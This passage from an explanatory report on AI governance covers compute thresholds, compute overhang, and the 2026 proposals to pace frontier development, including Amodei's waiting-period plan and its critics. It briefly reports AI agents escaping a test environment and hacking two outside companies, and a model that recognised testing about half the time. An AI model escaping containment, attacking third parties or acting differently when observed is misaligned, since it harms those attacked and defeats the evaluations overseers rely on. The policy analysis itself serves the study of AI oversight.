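| 3× | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 2 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years |

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and governments monitor every cluster that could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At 30% of peak speed, that covers clusters of about 4,300 or more H100s. If the compute needed to train the model falls a hundredfold, a cluster just below the limit could train it in about 90 days. To restore the original safety margin, governments would have to monitor every cluster with more than about 43 H100s. After another hundredfold fall, they would have to monitor single chips.

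The 60-fold rate probably includes gains from distillation, so it would probably not last under a worldwide cap, when developers would have no new teacher models to copy. But even at the 3-fold rate, a fixed threshold loses most of its margin within a few years.

Barnett therefore thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so inspectors could track and interview them. That would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.

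Thresholds also have to take effect before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few, so a chip shortage would then be little help. The weights (parameters) of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and a lab has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

### Compute overhang

Limits can also be risky when they end, because they could allow a sudden jump in capabilities. If governments cap training runs but manufacturers keep making chips, unused capacity builds up, which is called a compute overhang. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, labs will have 6.25 times (2.5 × 2.5) as much compute at the end of a two-year cap as at the start. The compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a 6.25-fold increase would take about 14 months.

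The size of the jump depends on what the limit covers. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3-fold a year:

| Limit, lasting two years | Sudden jump in effective compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | 6.25× |
| Ban on all training, with research and chip production continuing | 56× |
| Freeze on computing capacity through limits on making chips | none |

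Under a cap on run size, labs can still use better algorithms in permitted runs, so only chips build up. A complete ban on training also lets a nine-fold improvement in algorithms build up unused. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, cites this algorithmic overhang as a reason not to block training while a lab tests its previous model. A limit on chip production leaves no stockpile to release, so when it ends, compute can grow only as fast as factories make chips.

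The chip shortage of 2026 was mostly of this last kind. A power shortage could accidentally create an overhang if companies bought chips they could not power.

The figure of 6.25 is probably too high for a real cap. Labs would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models, and much of the new capacity would serve customers instead of sitting idle. But labs can quickly switch those chips back to training. Barnett also warns that a country expecting a worldwide ban could stockpile chips in advance.

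An overhang removes the intermediate models researchers could have learned from, although it doesn't bring capabilities forward compared with having no cap. A government could reduce this problem by lifting the cap gradually. Raising it about 17% a month would spread a 6.25-fold jump over a year, ignoring any chips added in the meantime.

### Whether scarcity squeezes safety work

Safety researchers need chips too, to run experiments and test models. If a lab is short of compute, it may cut their share to protect its products and its next model. Safety research without an immediate commercial use could suffer, as long-term research reportedly did at Google. Labs short of compute also have a reason to serve compressed models, which sometimes refuse fewer harmful requests than the originals.

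Limits could also help safety, because a lab that trains half as many frontier models can spend twice as long testing each one with the same staff. There is little public evidence on which effect is larger.

The evidence about one voluntary delay is better. Anthropic moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 others would follow.

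The number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer Anthropic became, since some issues may have been trivial. Still, the delay seems to have allowed more safety work while slowing capabilities only slightly. Lifland estimates that postponing the run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If so, most of the benefit came from moving people to safety work rather than from slowing frontier progress, and a compute shortage would not by itself cause that move.

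A pause also doesn't guarantee a clear answer about whether a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. The model recognised about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

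### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training and that labs might have to pace development so society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

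A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported on it the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

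The letter asked for the means to slow down later but did not ask labs to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress support this kind of preparation in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They take seriously the harm of delaying new medicines and other benefits, but they think governments should take cheap steps now in case fully automated AI research turns out to be as dangerous as the labs fear.

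Amodei's November essay was more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that American law should:

- require companies to assess risks before they train or use a new frontier model internally;
- require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders;
- place independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access of an employee;
- make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help improve future ones;
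- let the government block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period limits how soon a lab can use a model for research, and the capability threshold depends on evidence that the model is safe. None of these measures caps compute. Anthropic will start with a voluntary 14-day wait.

Amodei also wants stricter limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. InfoCom reports his reasoning that these limits would widen the American lead, which would give American companies room to develop models more carefully.

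### How much time the waiting period would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both analyses use the same group's model, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

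The delay is short because researchers keep working with the previous model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model from 60 days ago has about two-thirds of the newest model's time horizon, so research with it is slower. The delay still exceeds 60 days because slower research postpones the next model, which in turn slows research on the models after it.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. If each day of waiting produced 2.1 days of delay, as in the 60-day case, one extra year would require waiting about 174 days. That is almost twice the longest initial period he suggests, although he would let an agency extend it substantially.

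Lifland prefers to cap the compute that labs spend on AI research. Inspectors could measure compute without first agreeing on whether a model is safe, which is hard to judge when models can recognise tests. They would still have to distinguish research from serving customers, since both run on the same chips. Such a cap would slow progress more once AI does most of the research.

### Objections from both sides

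David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused the labs of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to control. According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission if they want to slow down.

The labs cite competition as the reason they don't slow down on their own. A lab that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't, so each prefers a rule that binds everyone. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's own safety framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Some forms of coordination between labs might also break antitrust law unless the government helps. But Anthropic's delay shows that a leading lab can slow down a little on its own, so competition doesn't excuse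 every failure to do so.

The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But the waiting period applies to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would mostly restrict Anthropic and its closest competitors. A law could reduce large companies' advantage by exempting developers well below the frontier.

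Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports requiring risk reports but doubts anyone can write rules for them that a determined company could not game. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

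Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected even Amodei's milder September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

The effect of an American delay depends on the size of the American lead. If the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a four-month delay would use up almost two-thirds of the lead, assuming China did not slow down. If they are 12 to 18 months behind, as DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors, it would use up about a quarter to a third. Chinese progress might slow somewhat too, because labs that distil American models would have to wait longer for better ones to copy.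 But Lifland thinks a slowdown of many years is necessary, which is longer than any plausible estimate of the lead, so it would need China's agreement.
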